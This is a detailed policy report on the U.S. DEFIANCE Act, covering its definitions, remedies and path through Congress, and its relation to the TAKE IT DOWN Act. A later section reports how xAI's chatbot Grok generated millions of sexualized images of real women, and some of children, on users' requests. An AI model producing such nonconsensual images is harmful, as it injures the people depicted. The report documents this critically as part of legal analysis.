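# The DEFIANCE Act in the House of Representatives after the Senate passed it in January 2026

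## What the DEFIANCE Act would change for people depicted in sexual deepfakes

The DEFIANCE Act would let people shown in sexually explicit deepfakes sue those who make or share the images. The U.S. Senate passed the bill on January 13, 2026, but the House of Representatives had not voted on it by December 2, 2026, and it is not law.

A sexually explicit deepfake is a realistic sexual image or video of an identifiable person, made or altered with software. Someone might use an app to remove the clothes from an ordinary photograph, or paste a face onto another person's naked body. The bill's full title is the Disrupt Explicit Forged Images and Non-Consensual Edits Act, and its Senate version is S. 1837. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a web page that tracks where members of Congress stand, lists the Senate bill as "held at the desk" in the House, which means the House has received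 it without sending it to a committee.

Since May 2025, publishing a sexually explicit deepfake of someone without consent has been a federal crime in most circumstances, but it is unclear whether federal law also lets the person depicted sue. The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837) would settle the question by rewriting a right to sue that Congress created in 2022 for real intimate images, so that it clearly covers deepfakes. The person depicted could then sue for money or a court order without needing a prosecutor to agree.

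### Which images count

The U.S. Congress' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* (2025), in the text that the Senate passed, calls each image it covers an "intimate digital forgery." To qualify, an image must be an intimate picture of an identifiable person and must falsely represent either the person or whatever makes the picture intimate. It must have been made with software or some other technical means, and altering a real photograph is enough. A reasonable person viewing the image as a whole must also be unable to tell it from an authentic one.

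The bill uses the definition of "intimate" in the 2022 law, which is codified as *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*. That definition includes exposed genitals, the pubic area, the anus, the nipple of a female past puberty, sexual fluids and sexually explicit conduct. It therefore excludes a fake picture of a woman standing in a bikini, even if she finds it degrading. The 2022 law mistakenly placed sexually explicit conduct in a sub-list about fluids, and S. 1837 would list it separately. The realism test also excludes cartoons and clumsy edits that nobody would mistake for a photograph. The test for whether someone is identifiable is looser. A face, a birthmark or information displayed with the picture, such as a name in the caption, is enough.

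Labelling the image as fake is no defence, because an image that meets the definition is still an intimate digital forgery even if a caption, a watermark or the context makes clear that it is not authentic. According to the bill's findings, labels do not reduce the harm, because the person has still lost control over her likeness and viewers who know the picture is fake have still seen it. Without this rule, any maker could add an "AI" label and argue that nobody was deceived.

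The bill would do more for people depicted in openly labelled deepfakes than defamation, the older claim for false statements that damage a reputation. George sketches how lawyers and judges could apply defamation law to deepfake pornography in *Defamation in the time of Deepfakes*. But a label probably weakens a defamation claim, because it is hard to call an openly labelled fake a false statement of fact.

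### Whom a victim could sue

The bill covers anyone who, without the consent of the person depicted, knowingly makes or holds a deepfake intending to disclose it, discloses one, or asks for one and receives it. The 2022 law defines "disclose" as to transfer, publish, distribute or make accessible, so sending a deepfake to a single friend counts. The bill does not cover someone who only opens an unsolicited deepfake, or who asks for one and gets no answer.

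Under a separate clause, a person who makes a deepfake without intending to show it to anyone would be liable if he knew, or recklessly disregarded, both that the person depicted had not consented and that making the image had harmed her or was reasonably likely to. The harm from an image that is never shared is not obvious. The clearest case is that the person depicted finds out about it, and courts would have to decide which other cases count.

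The plaintiff has to prove that the defendant acted knowingly, and that the defendant knew or recklessly disregarded that the plaintiff did not consent. Recklessness means, roughly, going ahead despite an obvious risk, so a defendant who had no reason to assume the plaintiff wouldn't mind has a weak defense in saying so. Consent must be affirmative, conscious, competent and voluntary, and free of force, fraud, misrepresentation and coercion. Consent to the making of an image does not establish consent to its disclosure.

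The exceptions in the 2022 law would carry over. They bar suits over commercial pornography, unless it was produced by force, fraud, misrepresentation or coercion. They also protect good-faith disclosures made to the police, in court proceedings, in medical care or to report unlawful content, as well as disclosures meant to help the person depicted. Another exception covers matters "of public concern or public interest", which leaves room for journalism. A defendant who made a deepfake of a politician would surely try to use it.

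### What a court could award

The main remedy is liquidated damages, a sum fixed in the statute that a winning plaintiff can recover without proving the amount of her loss. The sum is $150,000, rising to $250,000 if the defendant's conduct was connected to an actual or attempted sexual assault, stalking or harassment of the plaintiff, or directly caused someone else to commit or attempt one of those acts. For example, a man who posts a deepfake with the woman's address and causes strangers to harass her could owe the higher sum even if he never contacted her himself.

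Instead of the fixed sum, a victim can claim her actual damages, including any profits the defendant made from the images. To prove those profits, she has to show only his gross revenue. He then has to prove which expenses to deduct and how much of the money came from something else. The fixed sum will be larger for most victims, but the profits rule matters against people who run deepfake businesses.

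Under S. 1837, a plaintiff could also recover legal costs, including reasonable attorney fees, and the court could add punitive damages and order the defendant to delete, destroy or stop displaying the images. The 2022 law already provides for $150,000 in damages, fees and injunctions, but it has no $250,000 tier or rule on profits and doesn't mention punitive damages. It describes injunctions against displaying or disclosing an image but doesn't mention destroying it. Because S. 1837 would replace the relief provisions for every case under that law, people suing over real images would gain the new remedies too.

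A plaintiff would have ten years to file, counted from the day she reasonably discovers the violation or her eighteenth birthday, whichever is later. If a woman first discovered at age 30 that a schoolmate had made a fake of her when she was 15, she would have until age 40 to sue. The 2022 law sets no deadline of its own, so plaintiffs have the four years that a general federal statute allows for such claims.

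The bill also lists ways a judge may protect a plaintiff's privacy. The judge may let her use a pseudonym, require the parties to redact her identifying details or file documents under seal, and keep the images in the court's custody during discovery, when each side must hand evidence to the other. The judge may refuse any of these, but a victim who fears that a lawsuit will spread the images further could cite a specific provision when requesting them.

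### What existing law offers

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Civil Action for Disclosure of Intimate Images* (2022) describes the 2022 right to sue, which took effect on October 1 of that year, as the first federal law aimed at the unauthorized sharing of private intimate images. According to the Department of Justice's guide for victims, *Sharing of Intimate Images Without Consent*, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant shared an intimate image of her without consent and either knew she had not consented or recklessly disregarded whether she had. She can hire a lawyer or represent herself, but the government cannot represent her.

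It is unsettled whether this right extends to fabricated images. The 2022 law does not mention them, and the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains how a court could rule either way. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, the 2025 law that made publishing nonconsensual intimate images a federal crime, covers "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries" in separate offences. Courts usually presume that different terms mean different things, so a judge might conclude that the 2022 law, which uses only the first term, covers only real images. But the 2025 law also defines a digital forgery as an intimate visual depiction created by technological means, which suggests that forgeries are a type of intimate visual depiction and that the 2022 law already covered them.

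The second reading seems at least as good as the first, but the 2022 wording fits deepfakes awkwardly. It refers to the uncovered body "of an identifiable individual", and in a face swap the body is someone else's. A plaintiff today would have to win the argument over this wording before the court reached the merits of her case.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act helps victims in a different way, through criminal penalties. Publishing a sexually explicit deepfake carries up to two years in prison if it shows an adult and up to three if it shows a minor. When the victim is an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended harm or that the publication caused it, and that the material is not a matter of public concern. Threatening to publish a deepfake carries up to 18 months, or 30 months if it shows a minor. These offences do not cover making a deepfake or asking for one. They may not cover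 all sharing either, because the Act does not define "publish", and the Congressional Research Service notes that a court could decide that sending a deepfake to one other person does not count as publishing it.

Since May 19, 2026, the Act has also required websites and apps that host users' content to remove a nonconsensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid written request, and to make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, enforces this duty. The removal provisions mention only "intimate visual depictions", so the doubt about the 2022 law applies here too, but according to FTC advice that the Hays Post (2026) reprinted in September, the duty includes deepfakes. A victim whose request goes unanswered can complain to the agency, as the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down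 your intimate images* (2026) explains. In May the agency sent warning letters to a dozen websites, Newsroom America reported. If the agency sued a platform, the platform might still argue that federal law shields it from liability for what its users post, and the Act does not specify which law prevails. The Act gives victims no right to sue either the platform or the person who posted the image.

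All 50 states and the District of Columbia have some form of protection against nonconsensual intimate imagery, though many have gaps, according to *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* (2025), from the National Association of Attorneys General. New York's criminal law expressly includes digitally created images. Illinois has let victims of deepfakes bring civil claims since January 2024, according to Humanoid Liability, a website on AI and the law. S. 1837 would leave in place any state law that protects victims at least as well.

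### A worked example

Suppose a 19-year-old college student learns that a classmate used an app to turn her holiday photographs into a realistic nude video. He posted it on a public website and sent it to a friend who had asked for it.

Today her quickest remedy is to have the video removed. She can send the website a signed request that identifies the video and states that she did not consent, and the site then has 48 hours to take it down. She can also report the classmate to the police or the FBI. He could face up to two years in prison for posting the video publicly, but prosecutors decide whether to charge him. The friend who asked for the video has committed none of the Act's offences.

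If she wants compensation, her position under federal law looks like this:

| | Today | If S. 1837 were law |
|---|---|---|
| Damages from the classmate | $150,000 or her actual losses, but only if the court accepts that the 2022 law covers deepfakes | $150,000, or $250,000 if he was harassing her or the video led others to; or her actual losses plus his profits |
| Legal fees | Recoverable on the same condition | Recoverable |
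| Punitive damages | No express provision | At the court's discretion |
| Damages from the friend | None for asking and receiving | $150,000, if he knew or recklessly ignored that she had not consented |
| If the classmate had made the video and shown nobody | No claim under the 2022 law | $150,000, if he knew or recklessly ignored that it was likely to harm her |
| Court orders | Stop displaying or sharing the video | Delete or destroy it as well |
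| Time to file | Four years | Ten years from discovery |
| Privacy in court | A pseudonym, if the judge allows it | Express provision for a pseudonym, sealed filings and court custody of the video |

The change in the privacy row is smaller than it looks, because judges already allow pseudonyms. In July 2026 a federal judge in California let a group of women use them in a suit against xAI over deepfakes that its chatbot, Grok, had generated. Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reported that the judge found their fear of harm and retaliation reasonable. xAI had objected to the pseudonyms, though, and a clause in the statute would shorten such disputes.

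This student might not be able to collect $300,000, because the bill does not specify whether a plaintiff with two defendants can collect the fixed sum of $150,000 from each. A judgment is also worth only what the defendant can pay, and few college students have that much money. The sum may do more to deter people or bring about settlements than to compensate victims. This student knows whom to sue, but according to the bill's findings, many victims cannot determine who made the images, and S. 1837 contains no new means of identifying an anonymous poster.

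If she had been 16, her guardian or another family member could have sued on her behalf, or she could have waited and sued before she turned 28. A separate federal law already lets victims of certain child-exploitation crimes sue, and it may apply to some deepfakes of minors. The bill would stop her from collecting under both laws for the same images and conduct.

S. 1837 has no effective date and no clause that applies it to past conduct, and courts ordinarily presume that a new liability covers only what people do after it becomes law. If the classmate made and posted the video in the spring of 2026 and did nothing further with it, she would probably have no claim under the bill, even if the House passed it the following week. The longer the House takes to vote, the more conduct the bill is unlikely to cover.

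### Platforms and AI companies

The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837) would probably not make platforms liable for deepfakes that their users upload, although some reports of the Senate vote suggested that it would. Engadget's *Senate passes Defiance Act for a second time to address Grok deepfakes* described the bill as letting victims sue the people who "create and host" the images. S. 1837 has no clause on hosting. Read literally, it might cover a website that knows about a particular deepfake and leaves it up, because the website could be "making it accessible" and federal law generally counts a company as a person. But Section 230 of the Communications Act shields online services from most civil claims over content that their users post. S. 1837 makes no exception to Section 230 and provides that the bill shall not "impair, supersede, or limit" any other federal law, so a court would probably dismiss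 such a case at the platform's request.

Opinions have differed on whether the bill threatens platforms. Senator Cynthia Lummis objected that the 2024 version could expose platforms acting in good faith to a flood of lawsuits. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy group, praised the current version for targeting the people who make and share deepfakes and leaving platforms alone. Semblen records both views, and the bill's text fits the foundation's description better. A separate bill, the Deepfake Liability Act, is meant to put pressure on platforms. It would make their Section 230 protection depend on whether they meet a duty of care and run a reliable removal process. Deseret News (2025) covered the bill when Representatives Maloy and Auchincloss introduced it.

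It is less certain that Section 230 protects AI companies. *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) explains that the law is usually applied on the presumption that a user supplies the content and the platform carries it. That presumption looks doubtful when Grok generates an image from a user's request. Section 230 covers information from "another information content provider", and Lawfare points out that the statute's definition of a provider includes anyone responsible even "in part" for creating the information. xAI would find it hard to argue that it had no part in creating an image that its own model generated.

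A plaintiff suing an AI company under S. 1837 would still have to show that the company *knowingly* produced the deepfake. The company would reply that the user produced it and that no employee knew the image existed. The plaintiff might answer that it is enough for the company to know that its tool undresses real people on request. The bill has no clause on toolmakers that would settle this dispute, so such a suit would be possible, but its success would be uncertain.

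Such suits can proceed without the bill. In September 2026, a federal judge in California refused to pause a proposed class action against xAI over Grok deepfakes or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. On August 1, 2026, Minnesota banned apps and websites that let users generate nonconsensual sexualized images, with fines of $500,000. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) reported that xAI had failed to stop the law in court.

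## The bill's failure in 2024 and the passage of the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2025

S. 1837 is the second version of the DEFIANCE Act to pass the Senate and then await a House vote. The first, S. 3696, passed the Senate in July 2024 and expired in January 2025 without a House vote. The TAKE IT DOWN Act stalled in the House during the same period but became law in May 2025. Mike Johnson was Speaker throughout, so comparing the two bills gives some indication of what prompts House leaders to hold a vote.

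### Introduction in early 2024

Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois, the Democrat who then chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced S. 3696 on January 30, 2024, with Republicans Lindsey Graham and Josh Hawley and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Earlier that month, AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift had spread across social media. *The DEFIANCE Act of 2024*, a one-page summary of the bill by Durbin and Graham, used those images as its example of the abuse, and the timing suggests they were the bill's immediate prompt. But the problem was older, and the summary also cited a 2019 study which found that 96% of deepfake videos were nonconsensual pornography.

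Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat who had been the target of sexual deepfakes, introduced the House companion, H.R. 7569, in early March. It had four Republican and four Democratic cosponsors, according to her office's *Rep. Ocasio-Cortez Leads Bipartisan, Bicameral Introduction of DEFIANCE Act* (2024). By July, one more member of each party had signed on. GovInfo, the federal government's publishing site, lists no action on the bill after its referral to the House Judiciary Committee, chaired by Republican Jim Jordan.

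Durbin's own committee never voted on S. 3696 either. He tried instead to pass it on the Senate floor by unanimous consent, which avoids a recorded vote but lets a single senator block the bill.

### Lummis's objection

Durbin made his request on June 12, 2024. He told the Senate about an Illinois high school where at least 22 students had learned in March that they were depicted in deepfakes, including two girls whose prom photograph someone had altered to remove their clothes. He also said victims had no legal remedy, but this was an overstatement because the 2022 right to sue arguably applied and some states had their own laws.

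Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, objected. According to the Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request* (2024), she strongly supported the intent behind the bill but considered it "overly broad in scope." Her argument ran as follows:

- The bill's broad definitions and "wide net of liability" could hold back American technology.
- It extended liability to "third-party platforms that may unknowingly host this illicit content," and so would force online services to police their users' posts constantly.
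- Even platforms that tried in good faith to remove deepfakes could face a mass of frivolous lawsuits.
- Congress should aim at "publishers and knowing distributors" instead, as "the Cruz-Klobuchar bill" did.

The claim about platforms that unknowingly host deepfakes conflicts with the bill's text. The January version, which the Congressional Record (2024) prints in full, covered anyone who "knowingly disclosed" a deepfake or knowingly held one intending to disclose it. The defendant also had to know, or recklessly disregard, that the person depicted had not consented. A website that did not know a user had uploaded a deepfake would not have met these conditions.

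Lummis's worry about platforms acting in good faith is harder to dismiss. Like S. 1837, the January text did not exempt platforms, so a victim might have sued a website that took a week to remove a deepfake she had reported. Section 230 would probably have defeated the suit, but the website would still have had to hire a lawyer. But people can file hopeless lawsuits under any statute, and Lummis gave no reason to expect many under this one.

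Lummis did not identify which definitions she considered too broad. The best candidate is a clause that would have made a person liable for knowingly creating a deepfake without consent, even if nobody else saw it. The victim would not have needed to show that harm was likely. An AI company might reasonably have worried about that clause, but Lummis spoke about platforms that host images, and her objection was weaker for them.

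### The replies

Durbin immediately replied that "there is no liability under this proposed law for tech platforms." The bill's text contained no such exemption, but his statement was roughly right in practice because of Section 230. He also replied that the bill reached only people who acted knowingly or recklessly, which answered the claim about unknowing hosts.

Before Lummis spoke, Durbin had also quoted the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group that had endorsed the bill in a letter nine days earlier (CDT, 2024). The letter bears on whether the bill was too broad. CDT reasoned that many nonconsensual intimate images are not legally obscene, so the First Amendment protects them to some degree, and a law that restricts them because of their content must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. CDT thought the bill's main provisions would probably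 meet this test, because a plaintiff had to prove knowing conduct and at least recklessness about consent, and because the exceptions protected legitimate disclosures.

The technology industry did not share Lummis's fear. On June 25, 2024, the Software & Information Industry Association and two other trade groups wrote to the leaders of both Judiciary committees, including Jordan. Their letter, *Federal Legislation on Intimate Image Deepfakes* (SIIA, 2024), praised the DEFIANCE Act and similar bills for focusing on bad actors while "maintaining the shield that Section 230 provides." Because these groups represent the kind of company Lummis wanted to protect, their letter is the best evidence against her reading of the bill.

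The Cruz-Klobuchar bill that Lummis preferred was almost certainly the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced six days later. Lummis joined Cruz in introducing it (Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis, 2024). She was worried about burdens on platforms, yet this bill required them to remove images and the DEFIANCE Act did not. She may have thought that platforms could handle this requirement more easily than private lawsuits, because the duty begins only when a victim sends a request and a federal agency enforces it.

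### Whether the text changed before the Senate passed it

Lummis did not object when the bill came up again on July 23, and Tech Policy Press' *The US Senate's Passage of the Take It Down Act is Progress* describes the bill as having overcome her initial objection. The public record does not show whether Durbin changed the text to satisfy her, though that would be the obvious explanation.

Durbin's request in June already included a substitute amendment, a full replacement for the January text. The Congressional Record did not print that substitute, so nobody can compare it line by line with the version that passed. Durbin in June and Majority Leader Chuck Schumer in July both called their replacement the "Durbin-Grassley substitute," which suggests that the two were the same or nearly so. The wording was settled by July 11 at the latest, when, according to the Congressional Record, Durbin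 filed the bill as an amendment to the annual defense bill with the same operative provisions that the Senate passed twelve days later. The defense bill was a second possible route into law, but the DEFIANCE Act was not enacted that way.

The July text, also printed in the Congressional Record, added to the January text a harm requirement for people who make a deepfake without intending to share it. This narrowed the clause most open to the charge of overbreadth. The July text also made the bill tougher on defendants by adding punitive damages, the profits rule and the $250,000 tier. S. 1837 keeps all of these additions. Neither text had a clause exempting platforms or mentioning Section 230, so if new wording did persuade Lummis, it did not expressly address the platforms she had spoken about.

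Schumer asked for unanimous consent to take up the bill and adopt the substitute. Nobody objected, and the bill passed by voice vote without debate. "That, by the way, just to note, is the deepfakes bill," he told the chamber, according to the Congressional Record's *Disrupt Explicit Forged Images and Non-Consensual Edits Act of 2024* (2024). The senators did not explain what had changed since June.

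### Five months in the House

The House received S. 3696 on July 24, 2024, and held it at the desk, so its leaders could have scheduled a vote without waiting for a committee. They did not, and GovInfo lists no further action on the bill. The companion bill stayed in the Judiciary Committee.

Supporters tried to move the bill. Hawley said it was now "the House's turn," and Durbin urged House members to pass it quickly, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin Applauds Senate Passage Of His Bipartisan Bill*. On September 10, Ocasio-Cortez and Representative Ayanna Pressley led a roundtable on sexual deepfakes. Their guests were the actor Sophia Bush and Omny Miranda Martone, who runs the Sexual Violence Prevention Association and has been a victim of deepfakes. The Democratic Women's Caucus' *ICYMI* (2024) quotes Ocasio-Cortez as saying she was working with colleagues in both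 parties to get the bill to the president.

The Democratic Women's Caucus, whose members were then in the minority party, hosted the roundtable, and Ocasio-Cortez said that the Bipartisan Women's Caucus also took part. The event could draw attention to the bill, but it was not a committee hearing, and neither caucus could amend the bill, report it to the floor or schedule a vote.

On December 5, Encode (2024), an AI advocacy group, and 33 other organizations wrote to Speaker Johnson and Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries, asking the House to pass both the DEFIANCE Act and the TAKE IT DOWN Act in the few weeks left in the Congress. The signatories ranged from the conservative American Principles Project to the progressive group UltraViolet, and included the Software & Information Industry Association. They sent copies to Majority Leader Steve Scalise and to the leaders of the two House committees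 concerned. Lack of awareness among House leaders was therefore probably not why the bill died.

The 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025, and S. 3696 expired with it. Its supporters had to start again in both chambers.

### How the TAKE IT DOWN Act got through

The TAKE IT DOWN Act failed in the 118th Congress too. Representatives María Elvira Salazar, a Florida Republican, and Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat, introduced a House companion in July 2024. The Senate passed its version on December 3, as Ripon Advance's *Senate advances Salazar’s TAKE IT DOWN Act to protect revenge porn victims* reported. The House then had only a month to act before the Congress ended.

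The TAKE IT DOWN Act came close to passing in December 2024. Broadband Breakfast's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes House Commerce, But Not Without a Fight* (2025) reported that the bill was part of a government funding package that month before it was removed. It therefore had some support among the package's negotiators before Melania Trump became its best-known advocate.

In the new Congress it advanced quickly:

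1. **Senate passage.** The Senate passed the new version, S. 146, in February 2025, again unanimously. The previous Congress had left the bill close to finished, and Cruz, its lead sponsor, now chaired the Senate Commerce Committee.

2. **White House backing.** On March 3, Melania Trump joined Cruz and Salazar at the Capitol for a roundtable with victims. Donald Trump praised the bill in his address to Congress that week. Axios' *Former Biden official works to squash deepfakes bill worries* (2025) reported in April that Republicans needed little convincing.

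3. **Promises from House leaders.** Johnson, Scalise and Brett Guthrie, the chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, all attended the roundtable. Johnson said "we are anxious to put it on the floor," though he gave no timetable, Newsday (2025) reported. Scalise promised a quick floor vote once the committee had acted, and Guthrie said the bill would be a priority "in the next few weeks," according to The Washington Times (2025).

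4. **A committee vote.** Guthrie's committee approved the House companion, H.R. 633, by 49 to 1 on April 8.

5. **No changes to the Senate's text.** Democrats on the committee offered five amendments. One would have required the president to reinstate two members he had dismissed from the FTC, which was to enforce the law. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat, complained that Republicans were "categorically refusing" to amend the bill. Guthrie's reason, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Committee Passes Take It Down Act 49-1* (2025), was that keeping the Senate's wording would allow a House vote soon after the Easter break. Any change would have required the Senate to vote again.

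6. **A floor vote.** The House passed S. 146 on April 28, the day it was due back from that break. Leaders used suspension of the rules, a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, and Bill Sponsor, a site that tracks legislation, lists the result as 409 to 2.

7. **Signature.** Donald Trump signed the bill on May 19. At the ceremony he thanked his wife for her leadership on the issue, the White House (2025) reported.

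The House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act eight weeks after the roundtable. In 2024, the DEFIANCE Act had spent more than five months in the House without passing, although a summer recess and an election campaign took up much of that time.

| | DEFIANCE Act in the 118th Congress | TAKE IT DOWN Act in the 119th Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Democrats in both chambers, with Republican cosponsors | Republicans in both chambers, with Democratic partners |
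| Senate passage | July 2024, late in the term | February 2025, early in the term |
| Prominent backing | Advocacy and industry groups | The first lady and the president, as well as advocacy groups |
| Public promise of a House floor vote | None on record | Johnson and Scalise, March 3 |
| House committee | Judiciary: no vote | Energy and Commerce: 49 to 1 |
| House floor | No vote | 409 to 2 |

The TAKE IT DOWN Act passed even though it was no less controversial than the DEFIANCE Act. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), which had endorsed the DEFIANCE Act, considered the TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48-hour removal rule probably unconstitutional because it would encourage platforms to rely on automated filters. Some Democrats on the committee had enough doubts that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, commissioned a memo to reassure them. The DEFIANCE Act faced no comparable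 opposition in the House because no committee took it up.

It is harder to tell how much the first lady's support mattered. Axios called it "crucial," and the timing fits, since House leaders made their promises at her event. Axios' *House leaders ready to pass deepfakes bill backed by Melania Trump* (2025) noted that technology bills often struggle to become law and that this one was moving unusually fast. But she joined the campaign after the Senate had passed the bill twice, and it had already come close to enactment in December. House leaders were already willing to pass the bill, and her support probably made them want to pass it soon. A Republican sponsor and an early start may also have helped, and comparing two bills cannot separate these causes.

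### The second attempt

Durbin and Graham reintroduced the DEFIANCE Act as S. 1837 on May 21, 2025, two days after Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. In the House, Ocasio-Cortez now had a Republican co-leader, Laurel Lee of Florida, for the companion bill, H.R. 3562. The sponsors had reworded the definition of a deepfake, but the right to sue and the damages were essentially the same as in the bill the Senate passed in 2024.

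Axios reported that advocates expected the bill to advance smoothly and that its sponsors considered it the natural next step after the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Martone, whose organization had helped write the bill and pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act, expected the DEFIANCE Act to follow the same route, with the Senate passing it "very quickly" and the House following a few months later.

This was plausible because the Senate had already approved almost the same bill without a recorded vote, and the House had just voted overwhelmingly to make publishing sexual deepfakes a crime. Members who had voted for prison sentences were unlikely to consider it extreme to let victims sue. The bill also had CDT's support, so it avoided one of the free-speech objections that the TAKE IT DOWN Act had faced.

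But Martone also told Axios that the first lady was not then involved with the DEFIANCE Act, so the bill lacked the support that had helped bring House leaders to the roundtable in March. The forecast soon proved wrong about the Senate too. S. 1837 took nearly eight months to pass there, about twice as long as the TAKE IT DOWN Act took in 2025 to go from introduction to the president's signature.

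## Senate passage in January 2026 and the House's first response

The Senate referred S. 1837 to the Judiciary Committee in May 2025 and took no further action on it that year. In late December, users of the social media platform X began asking its AI chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. The Senate passed the bill on January 13, 2026, and within days House Speaker Mike Johnson said he supported it.

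### The images that Grok produced

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, owns X and makes Grok, which has a public account on the platform. A user could ask that account to alter a photograph of a real person, and Grok would post the result for anyone to see. Interest surged on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported in The New York Times that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between that day and January 8, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine days.

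One person affected was a 23-year-old student who gave her name as Maddie. On New Year's Day, she found that two strangers had used Grok to alter a picture she had posted of herself with her boyfriend at a bar. One had removed the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and the other had replaced the bikini with dental floss. Maddie and her friends reported the images to X but never got a response, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026).

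Two measures of the problem existed when the Senate voted: AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) and a count by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, which The Star reported. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, published larger estimates on January 22, nine days after the vote.

| Count | Images examined | Result |
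|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics, January 5 | More than 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal attire; 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger |
| Oh, in The Star, January 8 | Grok's posts over 24 hours, January 5–6 | About 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or undressed someone |
| Conger and colleagues, January 22 | 525,000 from January 1–7 | At least 41% were sexualized images of women, or 1.8 million over nine days |
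| CCDH, January 22 | A random 20,000 from December 29 to January 8 | 65% were sexualized, or about 3 million over 11 days, including some 23,000 of children |

The New York Times' total is the safer of the two because its reporters counted only images of women, called their estimate conservative and checked a selection of the results by hand. CCDH also counted images of men and children, and covered two more days. Its figure for children is scaled up from 101 images in the sample to Grok's overall output, which The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives as 4.6 million. With so few images, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 because of sampling error alone. AI Forensics' 2% figure is a different measure because it includes pictures of young people that were not sexualized.

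S. 1837 would have let victims sue over fewer images than these totals include, perhaps far fewer. CCDH treated underwear and swimwear as sexual, but the bill does not. It would not cover the picture of Maddie in a bikini, and whether it covered the dental floss picture would depend on what was exposed. None of the four counts separates out the images the bill would cover. But even 3% of The New York Times' total would be 54,000 images. For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for this material, hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos at its peak in 2023.

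### Reactions of governments

Indonesia restricted access to Grok on January 10 and Malaysia followed the next day (Fortune, 2026), making them the first countries to block the chatbot (Ng and Tarigan, 2026). On January 12, the day before the Senate vote, the British online safety regulator Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation into X. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Two weeks later, the European Commission (2026) opened a formal investigation into Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act.

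In the United States, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in January. Federal authorities did less, and Bloomberg Government's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported on January 19 that Grok was still operating in the country with "limited government intervention." The TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal rule would not bind platforms until May. Senators who wanted to respond quickly could turn to the DEFIANCE Act because the Senate had passed almost the same text in 2024.

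On January 8, X limited Grok's image generation to paying users. On January 14, the day after the Senate vote, xAI announced that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The Senate vote may have added to the pressure, but the two national blocks and the Ofcom investigation came first. Conger and colleagues found that the new limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still generate sexual content in private.

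### January 13 in the Senate

Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026) described the vote as a response to the uproar, and Durbin's speech that morning supports this. He told the Senate that Grok would undress women and underage girls on request and that X had still not stopped it. He also cited figures from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children showing that AI-generated child sexual abuse images rose from 5,000 in 2023 to more than 485,000 in the first half of 2025. But the Senate had passed the earlier bill without any such uproar, so the Grok images explain the timing of the vote better than they explain the lack of opposition.

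The Congressional Record (2026, pp. S143–S147) shows a short procedure. The Judiciary Committee had not voted on S. 1837, so Durbin first asked for unanimous consent to take the bill from the committee (a "discharge") and consider it immediately. Nobody objected. He then asked the Senate to treat the bill as read a third time, which is the last formal stage, and as passed. Senator Tim Sheehy, who was presiding, answered, "Without objection, it is so ordered." Graham could not attend, and no other senator spoke about the bill.

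The Senate made no amendments, so the House received the text that Durbin and Graham had introduced in May 2025. According to Bill Sponsor, the Senate notified the House on January 13, and the House received the bill and held it at the desk the same day.

The Senate passed S. 1837 by unanimous consent, so there is no vote count. The Senate's only roll call that day was on a motion about a health insurance rule, which failed 47 to 52, according to Senate Democrats' *Wrap Up for Tuesday, January 13, 2026* (2026). The Lobby News, a bill-tracking site, reproduces the U.S. Congress list of actions on the bill but shows 143 yeas and 147 nays beside its passage, although the Senate has only 100 members. The site has evidently mistaken the page numbers S143–147 for votes. It makes the same error with the bill's referral to committee in May 2025, for which it shows 3,059 yeas and 3,060 nays.

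Many news reports called the vote unanimous, which is accurate in that any senator could have blocked the bill, as Lummis did in June 2024, and none did. The lack of an objection does not show that all 100 senators supported the bill.

Durbin said that Ocasio-Cortez's bill had passed the House, but that bill, H.R. 3562, had been in the House Judiciary Committee since May. He also complained that X ignored reports of harmful images and said that the bill would let victims sue over "such reckless misconduct," although he had told Lummis in 2024 that tech platforms would face no liability. House members who worried about lawsuits against technology companies therefore had two conflicting statements from the bill's lead sponsor.

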